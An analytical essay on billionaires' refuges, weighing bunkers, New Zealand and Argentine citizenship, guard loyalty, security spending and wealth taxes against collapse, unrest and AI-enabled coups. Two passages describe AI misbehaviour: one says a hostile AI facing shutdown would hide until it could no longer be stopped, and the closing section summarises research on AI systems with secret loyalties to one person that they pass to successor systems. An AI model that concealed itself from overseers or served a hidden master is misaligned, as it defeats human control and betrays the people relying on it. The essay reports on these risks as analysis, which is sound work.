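The US armed forces have tested how well large sites cope when the grid fails, and the problems are usually small things that nobody had checked. In its Black Start exercises, the Army cuts a base's power for eight hours to see what the generators can run. The Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* lists clinics without backup power, no fuel for vehicles, spoiled food in the shops, and wiring oversights that could have been serious in a real outage. Practice helps a great deal. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, two Army sites that had done the exercise had power again within an hour, while one that had not took days, an Army official told Defense One (2025). A refuge owner who visits twice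 a year and has never switched off the mains is in much the same position as the site that had not done the exercise.

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced FORTRESS, a programme to make bases independent of the civilian grid. According to Cook (2026), in *What is FORTRESS?*, he wrote in a memo that most bases would have to be able to run on their own for at least three months. Lin (2026), in *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid*, reports that the Pentagon is still developing this requirement, which would cover water, fuel and communications as well as electricity. The Pentagon must still assess about 500 bases, and an official said that fully meeting the goal could take decades.

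A base is much harder to supply than a house because it may have thousands of people and a war to fight. Still, the world's best-funded military treats 90 days as an ambitious target, which suggests that long self-sufficiency is difficult. The British government advises households to keep enough food, water and cash for only three days.

Lake (2026) says in *The Pentagon and Britain are bracing for the power to go out* that the very rich have been planning for outages for years, and mentions Miami buyers who refuse to consider a house without a generator. A home generator works well after a hurricane, when fuel deliveries resume within days, but in a long collapse it would stop once its tank was empty. Running one continuously for a year would also take about 35 oil changes, at a typical interval of 250 hours.

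### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 is the best-known attempt to keep people alive in a sealed space without supplies from outside. It is a glass and steel complex in Arizona covering 1.27 hectares, with a farm, a small rainforest and a pool that served as an ocean. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. They grew their food and recycled their water and air, but their electricity came from outside.

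Oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5% in 16 months, which is like living at an altitude of roughly 4,000 metres. The crew became exhausted and slept badly, and in January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen. The geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and his colleagues later found that microbes in the rich farm soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. The rising carbon dioxide would normally have revealed the problem, but the building's bare concrete was absorbing much of it.

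Food was also short. The crew grew more than four-fifths of what they ate, but they lost an average of about a sixth of their body weight, most of it in the first year. The pollinating insects died out. About two weeks after the doors closed, one crew member cut off a fingertip in a farm machine and had to leave for surgery.

A version of Biosphere 2 for 20 people would cover nearly 70 times the floor area of the shelter in the example. Its oxygen problems matter little for an infrastructure collapse, because a refuge can let in outside air. The crew's hunger is more relevant, because they had training and reliable electricity and still could not grow quite enough food. An owner's family that started farming during an emergency would probably do worse, at least for the first year or two.

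### Would New Zealand be better than a bunker?

If a refuge has to work for many years, the country around it matters more than the building. Several researchers have compared islands on this basis. They mostly asked where an organised society could survive a global disaster and help humanity recover, not where one family would be safest.

In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island states as refuges from an extreme pandemic, using nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, New Zealand a close second and Iceland third. In 2022, they compared 38 islands on 13 factors relevant to surviving a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Australia and New Zealand again did best. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands did well on food, but they lack the manufacturing to keep an industrial society going without trade.

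Nick King and Aled Jones asked in 2021 which countries could keep a complex society running if the global economy collapsed. They took the 20 countries that scored best on an index of readiness for climate change and compared their farmland per person, distance from large populations that might be displaced, and ability to produce energy and goods at home. New Zealand ranked first, ahead of Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland.

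These results agree fairly well, but they are based on similar criteria, which favour isolation and surplus food, and New Zealand has plenty of both. The review by Jehn and colleagues, which drew on 152 documents, is also less independent than it looks, because Boyd co-wrote it. It finds no place that could withstand every kind of global catastrophe, and ranks Australia first overall. For infrastructure collapse, it favours Australia and New Zealand, provided they can keep trading. It also suggests Switzerland and Uruguay because they get much of their power from dams, but this is the review's own inference, and none of the studies it covers names either country. Uruguay, where Peter Thiel has land, may therefore be as good a choice as New Zealand, whose passport he holds.

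New Zealand's clearest weakness is fuel. It closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all of its refined fuel. Its farms could feed far more people than live there, but they and the lorries that carry the food run on diesel. The New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026) describes a reserve of about 90 million litres, roughly nine days of national use. According to a forum post by Scott3 in *2026 Fuel Prices & Security of Supply*, New Zealand must hold 90 days of fuel stocks, but only 21 days of diesel has to be in the country. Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026) reports that Australia had 34 days of diesel in October 2026, with 43 fuel ships on the way. Such ships might not arrive in a worldwide collapse.

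A rich owner could easily store enough diesel for one house, but shortages outside it would still cause trouble. If farms cut production and lorries stop, the neighbours go hungry, and the government decides who gets fuel from the national reserve. Rationing and making fuel from crops would both stretch the stocks a long way. New Zealand also has hydroelectric dams and makes its own nitrogen fertiliser. But Jehn and colleagues point to its small industrial base, and a country that cannot make a replacement tractor part or turbine bearing has to strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

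The ranking also depends on the disaster. A severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5°C and cut its crop yields by 8% to 61%, according to modelling cited in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. A cyberattack on the power grid would not change the weather, so farming in New Zealand would be much easier than in a nuclear winter.

### Weeks, a year or a decade without services

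Almost any well-stocked refuge would keep people alive through an outage of a few weeks. Over six weeks, 20 people need about half a tonne of food, 1,500 litres of diesel and 13 cubic metres of water. If the owner has tested the equipment, the chance that supplies last is probably around 95%. A family with a cellar, a water tank and a camping stove could do nearly as well, so great wealth adds more to comfort than to the chance of survival.

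Survival for a year is much less certain, with perhaps a 60% or 70% chance in a refuge that has its own well, solar panels and a full store of food. The stocks are affordable, and the more likely causes of failure are a broken pump or inverter with no spare, contaminated water, or an illness that needs a hospital. Someone who needs insulin could get through the year with a working refrigerator, but unopened insulin keeps for only two or three years even when cold.

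Over a decade, a bunker on its own would probably fail. Ten years of food for 20 people would weigh 47 tonnes, and some foods keep that long, but 130,000 litres of diesel would spoil long before the group used it up. Batteries and inverters would wear out too. About one person in a thousand gets appendicitis each year, so a group of 20 has nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one case in ten years, and appendicitis can kill without surgery. An estate could last if it became a working farm with a doctor, a mechanic and neighbours to trade with. Its owner would then depend on many people whose skills would matter more than money, and would have to live near them from the start or find a way to reach them.

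## Could owners reach their refuges and keep control of them?

An owner who lives elsewhere for most of the year has to notice the danger in time, travel to the refuge and get across the border. After that, the armed staff have to keep following the owner's orders.

### How much notice would there be?

Owners would have the most warning of mass unemployment. Layoffs appear in company announcements and government statistics months before they could lead to large-scale unrest, so an owner could move without rushing.

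A power seizure may follow years of warning signs and still surprise people when it happens. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television late one evening in December 2024, and soldiers were at the parliament within two hours. The attempt had failed by morning, but anyone who waited for proof would have been trying to leave under martial law.

An infrastructure collapse could come without warning. On 28 April 2025, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of electricity, some 60% of what it was using, in five seconds. That was an accident, and a planned attack could be just as sudden. The amount of warning is hardest to judge for a hostile AI. There might be years of public incidents first, or none, since a system at risk of being switched off would do better to stay hidden until people could no longer stop it.

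Owners who run AI companies may get earlier warning than anyone else, because they see test results before the public does. But a warning is useful only if false alarms are rare. Suppose some signal, such as an alarming test result, comes before 90% of AI catastrophes but also occurs twice a year when nothing follows. If the chance of a catastrophe in any year is 1%, an owner who left at every signal would make about 220 unnecessary trips for each necessary one. Most people would stop going after the third or fourth. An owner who waits for stronger evidence will probably leave at the same time as everyone else.

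### Pilots, fuel and closed skies

San Francisco is about 10,500 kilometres from Auckland. Only a large business jet can fly that far without refuelling, and it would normally carry a third pilot so the crew can rest. Few pilots would leave their families behind in an emergency. If each brings a partner and two children, the crew and their relatives come to 12 people. An owner's family of five brings the total to 17, which nearly fills the largest jets of this kind.

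The owner also has to reach the pilots. In a blackout that takes down the phone network, somebody would have to drive to their homes, and the airport's fuel pumps might have no power. Keeping the plane fueled and housing the crew next to the runway would solve both problems, but the owner would have to pay several people to wait for years.

Governments can also close their airspace. On 11 September 2001, US controllers ordered all civil aircraft to land, and about 4,500 did so within a few hours, many of them far from their destinations. Airlines started flying again two days later, but many private aircraft had to wait longer.

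A nearer refuge avoids most of this. JC Cole, a former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, is developing refuge farms within three hours' drive of New York, according to *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022). But millions of hungry New Yorkers would be just as close to the farms. Peter Thiel has dealt with the travel problem more thoroughly by moving to Buenos Aires in advance, which leaves only a short trip across the river to his land in Uruguay.

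### New Zealand's border

New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except its citizens and residents on 19 March 2020 because of Covid-19. New arrivals had to spend two weeks in a government-run hotel, and there were too few rooms. Even people with New Zealand passports struggled for months to get one, according to the NZ Herald.

Immigration New Zealand's *Y3.30 People who may be granted entry permission* (2021) lists who else could enter from January 2021, including a citizen's partner and dependent children if the family travelled together. An owner with a New Zealand passport could therefore have brought his family, but his bodyguards would have needed a separate exemption.

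Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was allowed into New Zealand that same month after his child fell ill in Fiji and needed hospital treatment in Auckland. Health officials received the request on 11 January, and an air ambulance carrying a New Zealand intensive-care nurse set out the next day, RNZ (2021) reported. When the visit became public in August, the government confirmed that Page was a resident. But residency alone would not have let him in, according to The Business Standard's *Google co-founder Larry Page is a New Zealand resident, government says*, and he did not yet have it when he arrived. The immigration agency later said it had been unable to process his application while he was abroad and had approved it on 4 February.

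Page's case shows that officials will make exceptions, but they made this one for a sick child. It is weak evidence of how they would treat a healthy billionaire who landed during a global catastrophe, when many other people would also be asking for exceptions.

New Zealand has since made it easier for rich foreigners to own a home there. Its investor visa offers residence to people who invest NZ$5 million (about US$3 million) in riskier assets for three years, or NZ$10 million in safer ones for five, according to Global Law Experts. Visa holders do not have to live in the country, but until 2026 a general ban on foreign buyers applied to those who had not spent enough time there. Since 6 March 2026, investor-visa holders have been able to buy or build one home worth at least NZ$5 million. They still need official consent, which should take about five working days, according to Bell Gully's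 *Overseas Investment Act update*.

The new rule is more useful for buying a mansion than a refuge. It excludes farms and, according to Anderson Lloyd's *Changes to the Overseas Investment Act for Active Investor Plus visa holders* (2026), larger plots beside a lake or the sea. An investor who wants enough land to feed 20 people has to apply through the older, stricter process. The law still describes foreign ownership of sensitive land as a privilege, according to LINZ, the government agency that handles applications.

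### Why Thiel could not build his lodge

Citizenship exempts an owner from the rules on foreign buyers, but not from planning laws. Thiel, a New Zealand citizen since 2011, owned 193 hectares at Damper Bay on Lake Wānaka through his company Second Star. The company wanted to build four grass-roofed buildings there for up to 30 guests. It described the project in its application as a luxury lodge for visitors, and it is unclear whether Thiel also meant it as a refuge.

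In 2022 three commissioners refused consent for the complex on behalf of the Queenstown Lakes District Council. The site lies in an area the district plan classes as an outstanding natural landscape, where new buildings must be "reasonably difficult to see". The complex would have stretched 330 metres, and the commissioners found it "very large, very long", the Otago Daily Times reported. They also thought it would be too visible from a public walking track and would dominate the landscape, and they complained that parts of the design were unclear.

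Second Star appealed to the Environment Court and lost in 2024. Judge Prudence Steven found that the proposed screening would not hide the buildings well enough from several points on the track, and that the plan would not protect the landscape. The company did not appeal to the High Court, according to the Otago Daily Times' *US billionaire appears to give up on lodge build*. Second Star lost even though the council had met with it privately. The judgment criticised the council for not telling the lodge's opponents about those meetings, the Otago Daily Times' *Lodge's fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails* reports.

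An ordinary rule about views was enough to stop the lodge, regardless of what anyone thought of billionaires or bunkers. A smaller building, or one mostly underground, might well have won consent. But the state also has power over a refuge after it is built. New Zealand's 2002 civil defence law gave officials the power to requisition land, buildings, vehicles, food and medicines in a declared emergency, and a well-stocked estate would be an obvious target.

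### Argentina's passport for sale

Argentina announced on 2 October 2026 that it would offer citizenship to foreigners who pay its Treasury $350,000 or put $800,000 into a special government bond for seven years. A family of four would pay $500,000, according to ABC News' *Debt-saddled Argentina pitches 'golden passport' scheme to woo wealthy foreigners* (2026). The government expected to open applications before the end of the year. The bond pays no interest, and applicants must pass checks on their identity, background and source of money, according to Barberia's *Ciudadanía por inversión* (2026).

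Argentina has advantages as a refuge. It grows far more food than it consumes, produces its own energy and is far from any likely war. A trade-journal editor quoted by ABC News calls the region "the ultimate Plan B destination". Advisers who arrange second citizenships also like the idea, though they have a business interest in it. *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes one as saying that residence permits "can go away" and that only citizenship guarantees a right to stay.

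The legal basis of this citizenship is shaky, however. President Javier Milei created the investment route by emergency decree in May 2025, without a vote in Congress. On 18 June 2026, a federal appeals court found the decree's citizenship reforms unconstitutional in the case of an ordinary applicant, Yana Volosh, because Congress had been in session and there was no emergency. IMI's *Court Faults Milei's Use of a Decree to Overhaul Citizenship* stresses that the ruling applies only to Volosh and that investors were not before the court. But the investment route depends on the same decree. On 30 June, the national electoral court (Cámara Nacional Electoral) also held in *Y, L s/nacionalidad y ciudadanía* (2026) that the decree could not take citizenship decisions away from judges. Congress could fix much of this by passing a law, but until it does, a later court or government might question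 a buyer's passport. Malta's scheme had similar trouble in April 2025, when the European Union's highest court ruled that selling citizenship broke EU law.

Argentina's history is a larger worry. The country has been through military coups, several debt defaults and runaway inflation. In December 2001 the government froze bank withdrawals, riots broke out, and cash became so scarce that provinces printed their own notes. Nick Burns, in an opinion piece for UnHerd (2026), thinks that if Milei stumbles, the Peronist opposition will probably bring back capital controls, which limit how much money people can take out of the country. Milei faces an election in 2027, when nearly $25 billion of foreign-currency debt falls due. An owner can protect his money by keeping it abroad, as one adviser recommends to Osmonbekov, but that doesn't protect his house. If AI caused mass unemployment around the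 world, a country with this record might be one of the first to have serious unrest.

### The guard problem

Suppose the owner arrives safely and the government leaves him alone. He still has to worry about his own guards.

Rushkoff gives the best-known account of this problem. The five men he met in the desert worked in technology investing and hedge funds, and at least two were billionaires. The head of a brokerage firm, whose bunker was nearly finished, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" By "the event" they meant any collapse, from a virus to a malicious computer hack. Another man had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound when he signaled, but it was unclear how he would pay them once even his cryptocurrency was worthless. The men rolled their eyes when Rushkoff suggested treating the guards as friends now.

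A former bodyguard of a billionaire with a bunker told a BBC reporter that in a real emergency, his team's first priority would be to kill their boss and get into the bunker themselves. The reporter did not think he was joking.

Both stories are anecdotes. Rushkoff names none of the five men, so nobody can check his account with them, and the story suits his argument that the rich want to escape from everyone else. The bodyguard is one unnamed man describing a team he had already left, and talking about killing an employer is much easier than doing it. Some guards have turned on the people they protected. Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and auctioned off the throne, and two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead in 1984. But most guards never attack their employers, and Gandhi's killers wanted revenge rather than her property.

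The argument does not depend on the anecdotes, because it follows from what each side has to offer. A guard has reason to stay loyal while

r × L + F > G

where r is the chance, in his view, that courts and banks will return, L is what he would lose if they did (his back pay and probably his freedom), F is the cost of a mutiny to him, including the risk of being shot and his own conscience, and G is what he would gain from taking over.

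If the shelter for 20 people with a year of food held a family of eight and 12 guards, the food would last 12 months. Without the family, it would last the guards 20 months. In a six-week blackout, the guards would not need the extra food, and one who shot his employer would face a murder trial once power returned. After six months without any sign of a government, r is much lower and the food matters much more. The guard problem therefore grows with the length of the collapse, as the supply problem does.

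Guards might also go home. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 250 New Orleans police officers, nearly 15% of the force, left their posts without permission. Most of the force stayed, but officers could expect their department to survive the storm and keep paying them, while guards at a private refuge might not expect the same of their employer in an AI catastrophe.

### Why locks and threats fail

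The guards have the weapons and can take the owner's food and shelter, so he can't rely on offering these in place of wages. His bargaining power depends on what they can't take by force, such as medical training, knowledge of how to repair the water system, or friends nearby who would trade with the group only for his sake. He can also promise a large reward once the economy recovers, which has some value as long as the guards expect a recovery. Skill at raising money or running a software company would not help much, so a billionaire could easily be less useful to the group than any other adult in the bunker.

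Rushkoff's five men considered putting combination locks on the food and keeping the numbers secret. This would give the guards a reason to keep the owner alive, but not to obey him. They could lock him in a room and demand the combination, threaten his children, or cut the food store open with an angle grinder. He couldn't credibly threaten to let everyone starve, because his family would starve too. He would also have to open the store every day or two, so someone would eventually see the combination.

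The men also discussed making guards wear "disciplinary collars" in return for their survival. Armed guards would probably refuse. If the owner did persuade them, he would have to guard the controls day and night and trust whoever repaired the collars. The collars would also give guards who might have stayed out of decency a strong reason to want him dead.

### Relatives, shared ownership and neighbours

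Family ties affect guards' loyalty more than any device could. Relatives have reasons besides pay to protect one another, but few families include a dozen trained guards. The owner can instead invite the guards' families, which removes the guards' main reason to leave and gives them a reason to avoid a gunfight that would endanger their home. If each of the 12 guards brings a partner and two children, the shelter has 56 people instead of 20, and a year's food for 20 lasts about 130 days. Feeding everyone for a year would take about 13 tonnes of dry food, which a billionaire can easily afford. Space is a harder problem, since each person would have less than 90 square feet.

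Owners could go further by sharing ownership with their staff. If the guards, the mechanic and the doctor each own part of the refuge and have a vote in how it runs, they have much less to gain by seizing it. The deeds would mean little after a collapse, but the habit of deciding things together might survive. However, the founder becomes one member among many, which he may have bought a refuge to avoid.

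Cole's farms are the nearest thing to this in Rushkoff's account. For $3 million, an investor would get a place in a guarded compound and a stake in a network of local farms. Cole wanted a doctor and a dentist at each site and hoped to train young farmers. He told Rushkoff, "The only way to protect your family is with a group." He worried less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby at the end of the drive, asking for food, and he thought the best defence was for the neighbours to have enough to eat. When Rushkoff wrote, Cole had not persuaded any investors. His failure is weak evidence about billionaires in general, but other refuges without the shared farms were attracting more money.

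Guards are probably less likely to turn on their employer than the bodyguard's story suggests. People in disasters help one another more often than they do in films. Guards who killed their employer would also have to live with colleagues willing to kill for supplies, and might have to fight over who was in charge. A reasonable guess is that an owner who treated his hired guards well would keep control through a few weeks of collapse about 95% of the time, and through a year perhaps 70%. Over a decade, he would probably keep a place in the group only if the others wanted him there.

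### Robot guards

Rushkoff's five men also thought of replacing the guards with robots, if someone could build them "in time". As of 2026, machines can do much of a guard's watching. Cameras, motion sensors and small drones are cheap. Some industrial sites use four-legged robots for patrols, such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which runs for about 90 minutes on a charge.

Machines can do some of the fighting too. Ukraine's army uses remote-controlled vehicles armed with machine guns, and one unit reported that a single vehicle had held a frontline position for about six weeks, though soldiers had to service and reload it roughly every two days. General-purpose robots are less developed. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Robots are improving quickly,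 so an owner might be able to buy a much more capable robot guard within a few years.

For now, robots would reduce the number of guards an owner needs, but the owner would still have to trust the people who run them. Two technicians who charge, repair and reprogram the machines might replace a dozen armed men. The owner could befriend two people more easily than 12, and would need less room to house their families. But either technician could take control of all the robots by changing a password, whereas a guard planning a mutiny has to persuade other guards to join him.

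The owner would also come to depend on AI and the companies that supply it. A robot that relies on a model in a distant data centre becomes much less useful when the connection fails. One that runs entirely on its own computer avoids this problem, but it gets no security updates once it is cut off, and attackers may find flaws in it. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. AI systems have since become far better at finding such flaws. Robot guards might protect an owner from his own staff and a hungry crowd, but a hostile AI that broke into their software would control armed machines inside the refuge.

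## Would wealth and private security protect owners from mass unemployment and unrest?

During mass unemployment, an owner's money would still buy food, lawyers and guards, and guards might even be cheaper to hire because so many people would be looking for work. A bunker would therefore add little, and the trouble could last for decades, which is too long to wait out underground. The owner's main worries would be losing the fortune and being attacked by someone armed.

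### Why owners might get richer

When a company replaces a worker with an AI system that costs less, the saving goes to its shareholders unless competition forces it to cut prices. The biggest winners would probably be people who own things AI needs, such as chips, data centres and models. The owner of a law firm that bills by the hour could easily lose money.

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Their share for the full year is on track to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

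These figures do not show that AI is the cause. Labour's share has declined gradually since about 1970, and different economists have blamed foreign trade, weaker unions and the power of large companies. Gross income also includes depreciation, which grows as companies buy more computers and software that wear out or go out of date quickly. AI could also lower the share without eliminating any jobs, if chip makers' profits grew faster than wages.

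### Falling demand and asset prices

Owners' profits depend on customers, and most customers live on wages. Suppose a country's income is 100, split equally between workers and owners of capital, and AI shifts 10 from wages to profits. Owners are then 20% richer. But if workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend 40%, household spending falls from 67.5 to 62, or about 8%. Companies then sell less unless investment, exports or government spending makes up the difference. If total income shrank as a result and owners kept their 60% share, it would have to fall by a sixth to erase their gain. That would be a deeper slump than any in the United States since the early 1930s, so owners as a group could still come out ahead in a severe recession.

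Share prices can fall much further than profits. US shares lost more than half their value between October 2007 and March 2009, and shares in a single company can swing more. According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), an investment in its shares lost about 64% in 2022, then grew more than fivefold by the end of 2025. Someone with $10 billion who lost 64% would still have $3.6 billion, which is enough to live as before.

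Debt makes such a fall dangerous. An owner who had borrowed $5 billion against those shares and spent it would be bankrupt. Mark Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million of his Meta shares, worth about $7.9 billion at the end of 2025, as security for loans. To avoid a forced sale, Meta limits the loans to 5% of the value of his whole holding at the time he borrows. Limiting debt in this way, or owning many different assets, protects against a crash far better than physical security does.

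### The California billionaire tax

In 2017, technology executives feared a backlash over AI and jobs. Reid Hoffman told Evan Osnos that many people were asking whether the country would turn against the wealthy and new technology, and whether disorder would follow. Voters can also express that anger peacefully, such as through higher taxes on the wealthy. In the Great Depression, Congress raised the top rate of income tax from 25% in 1931 to 63% in 1932, and to 79% by 1936.

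A recent vote in California tested how well billionaires can defend themselves against taxes. Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of every Californian worth more than $1 billion. A health workers' union proposed it mainly to pay for healthcare after a federal law cut funding, not in response to AI, and said it would raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026).

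The campaign cost $378 million, less than 0.4% of what the tax would have raised. For billionaires as a group, it was worth the money if it lowered the chance of the tax by even half a percentage point. Money was probably not the only reason they won. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) also credits the well-known Democrats who opposed the measure, including Governor Gavin Newsom.

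Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo it. The union has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund healthcare, and a few years of mass unemployment could easily win over the 3% of voters it needed.

Taxes on high incomes did much better in 2026. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's approved a rate of 8.4% at that level, ABC News reports. These taxes take much less from billionaires who draw small salaries (Zuckerberg's is $1 a year) and hold their fortunes in shares they never sell.

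### What moving away does and does not shield

Proposition 40, California's proposed tax on billionaires, would have applied to those who lived in the state at the beginning of 2026, ten months before the vote. Owners would have had to move before then to avoid it. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, expected a court challenge to that rule and thought the outcome uncertain. Owners who plan to leave therefore need as much warning of a tax as of a blackout, because a legislature can tax people based on where they lived before the law passed.

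Threatening to leave can help owners even if none of them go. California depends heavily on the rich for its income tax, and opponents of Proposition 40 warned that billionaires would move and pay their taxes elsewhere. That warning is more believable when an owner has a house in Texas.

American citizens who move abroad still owe federal income tax. A rich citizen can reduce his later taxes by giving up citizenship, but he usually has to pay a large tax first, calculated as though he had sold everything he owned the day before renouncing.

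An owner who moves abroad still holds shares in American companies that American law can reach. Meta is a Delaware company, and Delaware law treats shares in such companies as located in Delaware, even if their owner is in Auckland. In 2022 the US Treasury froze a Delaware trust that held more than $1 billion and that it linked to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire who was neither an American nor living in the United States. Peter Thiel has moved to Buenos Aires, but American courts can still reach his shares in Palantir, another American company.

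Outright seizure by the government is the least likely of these losses while the courts still work. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. Lawyers disagree about whether the federal government could tax wealth directly.

### Attacks on AI executives

People have already attacked and threatened AI executives, even without mass unemployment. On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Authorities said he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. Two days after that attack, two people allegedly fired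 at the house from a car, but it is unclear whether they were aiming at Altman (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, 2026).

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has received a series of threats. In April a man followed an employee into its San Francisco lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed", according to Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*. Another man, who had applied for a job under a false name, allegedly threatened to harm employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work. In August a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights", though he later said he had been joking.

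In 2025 the known cases were fewer and less serious. That November, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat from someone formerly linked to a protest group.

Little of this was about jobs. The man accused of the Molotov attack had apparently written that AI would cause human extinction, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. Someone who fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home that spring left a note that read "no data centers". The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the person who attacked Altman's home was most likely just disturbed, but he saw a parallel with the anger at factory owners during the Second Industrial Revolution.

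There is little good data on how fast the danger is growing. The security company Liferaft counted a sevenfold rise in online threats between late February and May 2026, but it sells protection against such threats, and its count includes threats to data centres. A broader study found 424 reported incidents aimed at executives in all industries worldwide from 2003 to 2025. Security Management's *Executive Targeting Incidents Doubled in 2025, Report Finds* says that by the end of October 2025, the year's total was already double that of 2024. The risk is clearly higher for the best-known AI executives than for most. If about a dozen people are as prominent as Altman, one alleged attempt on a life in a year would mean an annual rate of about 8%, though a single case is a weak basis for any rate.

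The Depression gives some idea of the dangers mass unemployment might add. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, but crowds did not storm the mansions of the rich. Kidnappers were a more serious danger. They took the brewer William Hamm in 1933 and the banker Edward Bremer in 1934, for ransoms of $100,000 and $200,000. In 1932, several thousand unemployed people marched on a Ford factory in Michigan, where police and company guards shot and killed at least four of them. The guards protected the factory, but the killings made Ford more hated.

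### What companies spend on guards

Companies pay for much of their executives' protection, and US-listed companies have to disclose what they spend. Anthropic spent $2.75 million on guarding Amodei in 2025, more than four times his base salary, and another $1.29 million on guarding his sister Daniela, the company's president. Meta spent about $8.5 million on Zuckerberg's security and gave him a further $14 million allowance for himself and his family.

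| Executive | Company | Year | Security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 2025 | $22.5 million |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 2024 | $24.4 million |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | 2024 | $6.8 million |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 2025 | $2.75 million |
| Tim Cook | Apple | 2024 | $1.4 million |
| Elon Musk | Tesla | 2024 | $0.5 million |

The figures for Pichai, Cook and Musk come from Fortune (2025), which notes that Musk's is only a small part of the real cost because he has his own security companies. The $27 million figure that journalists often give for Zuckerberg in 2024 includes private flights.

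Fear of AI cannot explain most of this. Meta's spending on Zuckerberg fell in 2025, and its total for his security and flights was about as high in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Paying for executives' security is also spreading well beyond technology companies. The share of S&P 500 companies that do so rose from 23.6% in 2021 to 37.8% in 2025, and median spending among those companies more than doubled to $130,468, according to Chen (2026), in *Early Look*. Part of the reason is that a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

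The Californian electricity company Edison International may be a better guide to what AI companies would do if the public blamed them for mass unemployment. Chen reports that the company's security spending rose almost 50-fold in a year, from $94,276 to over $4.5 million, after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 and Thompson's death. Even the higher figure is trivial for a large company.

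### Which harms guards, walls and foreign homes reduce

Guards and walls work well against the attackers seen so far, who have come alone or in pairs. A fence keeps a petrol bomb away from the house, and a strong room only has to hold until the police arrive. Guards and walls would work less well against a crowd of thousands, and the owner would then depend on the police like everyone else. They also don't protect the owner's wealth from taxes or a falling share price.

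A foreign home helps protect its owner from violence if the unrest is local and he is willing to leave. Moving there can lower some taxes, but only if he moves before the law's cut-off date. To lower his US federal tax, he usually also has to give up his citizenship. The home doesn't protect his company's staff, who stay behind. The threats against Anthropic included threats to its employees' children, and it would be hard to give thousands of families the protection that the Amodeis have.

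A billionaire can easily afford private security, but it intrudes on his daily life. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five full-time people. At $100 an hour, that costs $876,000 a year, so Amodei's $2.75 million would pay for about three guards at a time, or fewer after paying for cameras, cars and drivers. The owner cannot easily go for a walk alone, and a dozen or more employees know where his children go to school. Fewer strangers would come near a remote estate, but it would be harder to run a San Francisco company from there.

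Being less famous would protect owners more than any of this. According to Fast Company Middle East, Meta told shareholders that Zuckerberg is "synonymous with Meta", so anger at the company often falls on him. Someone who quietly owned $10 billion of shares in AI companies would gain just as much from falling wages, but hardly anyone would know where he lived.

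## Would a refuge help if someone used AI to seize power?

How much a refuge would help against someone who used AI to seize power depends mostly on whether that person can reach it. Someone who has taken over the government can ignore the rules that courts enforce on taxes and lawsuits, and might treat a billionaire as a rival, a source of money or an expert to put to work. Ilya Sutskever had this kind of danger in mind when he proposed a bunker to protect OpenAI's scientists from governments.

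### How AI could make it harder to escape a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine how AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials who can now stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. Fugitives, too, have often relied on such people.

A head of state could have military and police AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. Human officials sometimes warn friends, take bribes or let a wanted person through an airport. An AI system that follows only the ruler's orders would do none of this unless someone tricked or hacked it.

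AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A developer could train a system to behave normally while secretly serving one person, and a system that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on. An owner who relied on AI to run the refuge's cameras, locks and guard robots might discover during the coup that the AI was serving someone else.

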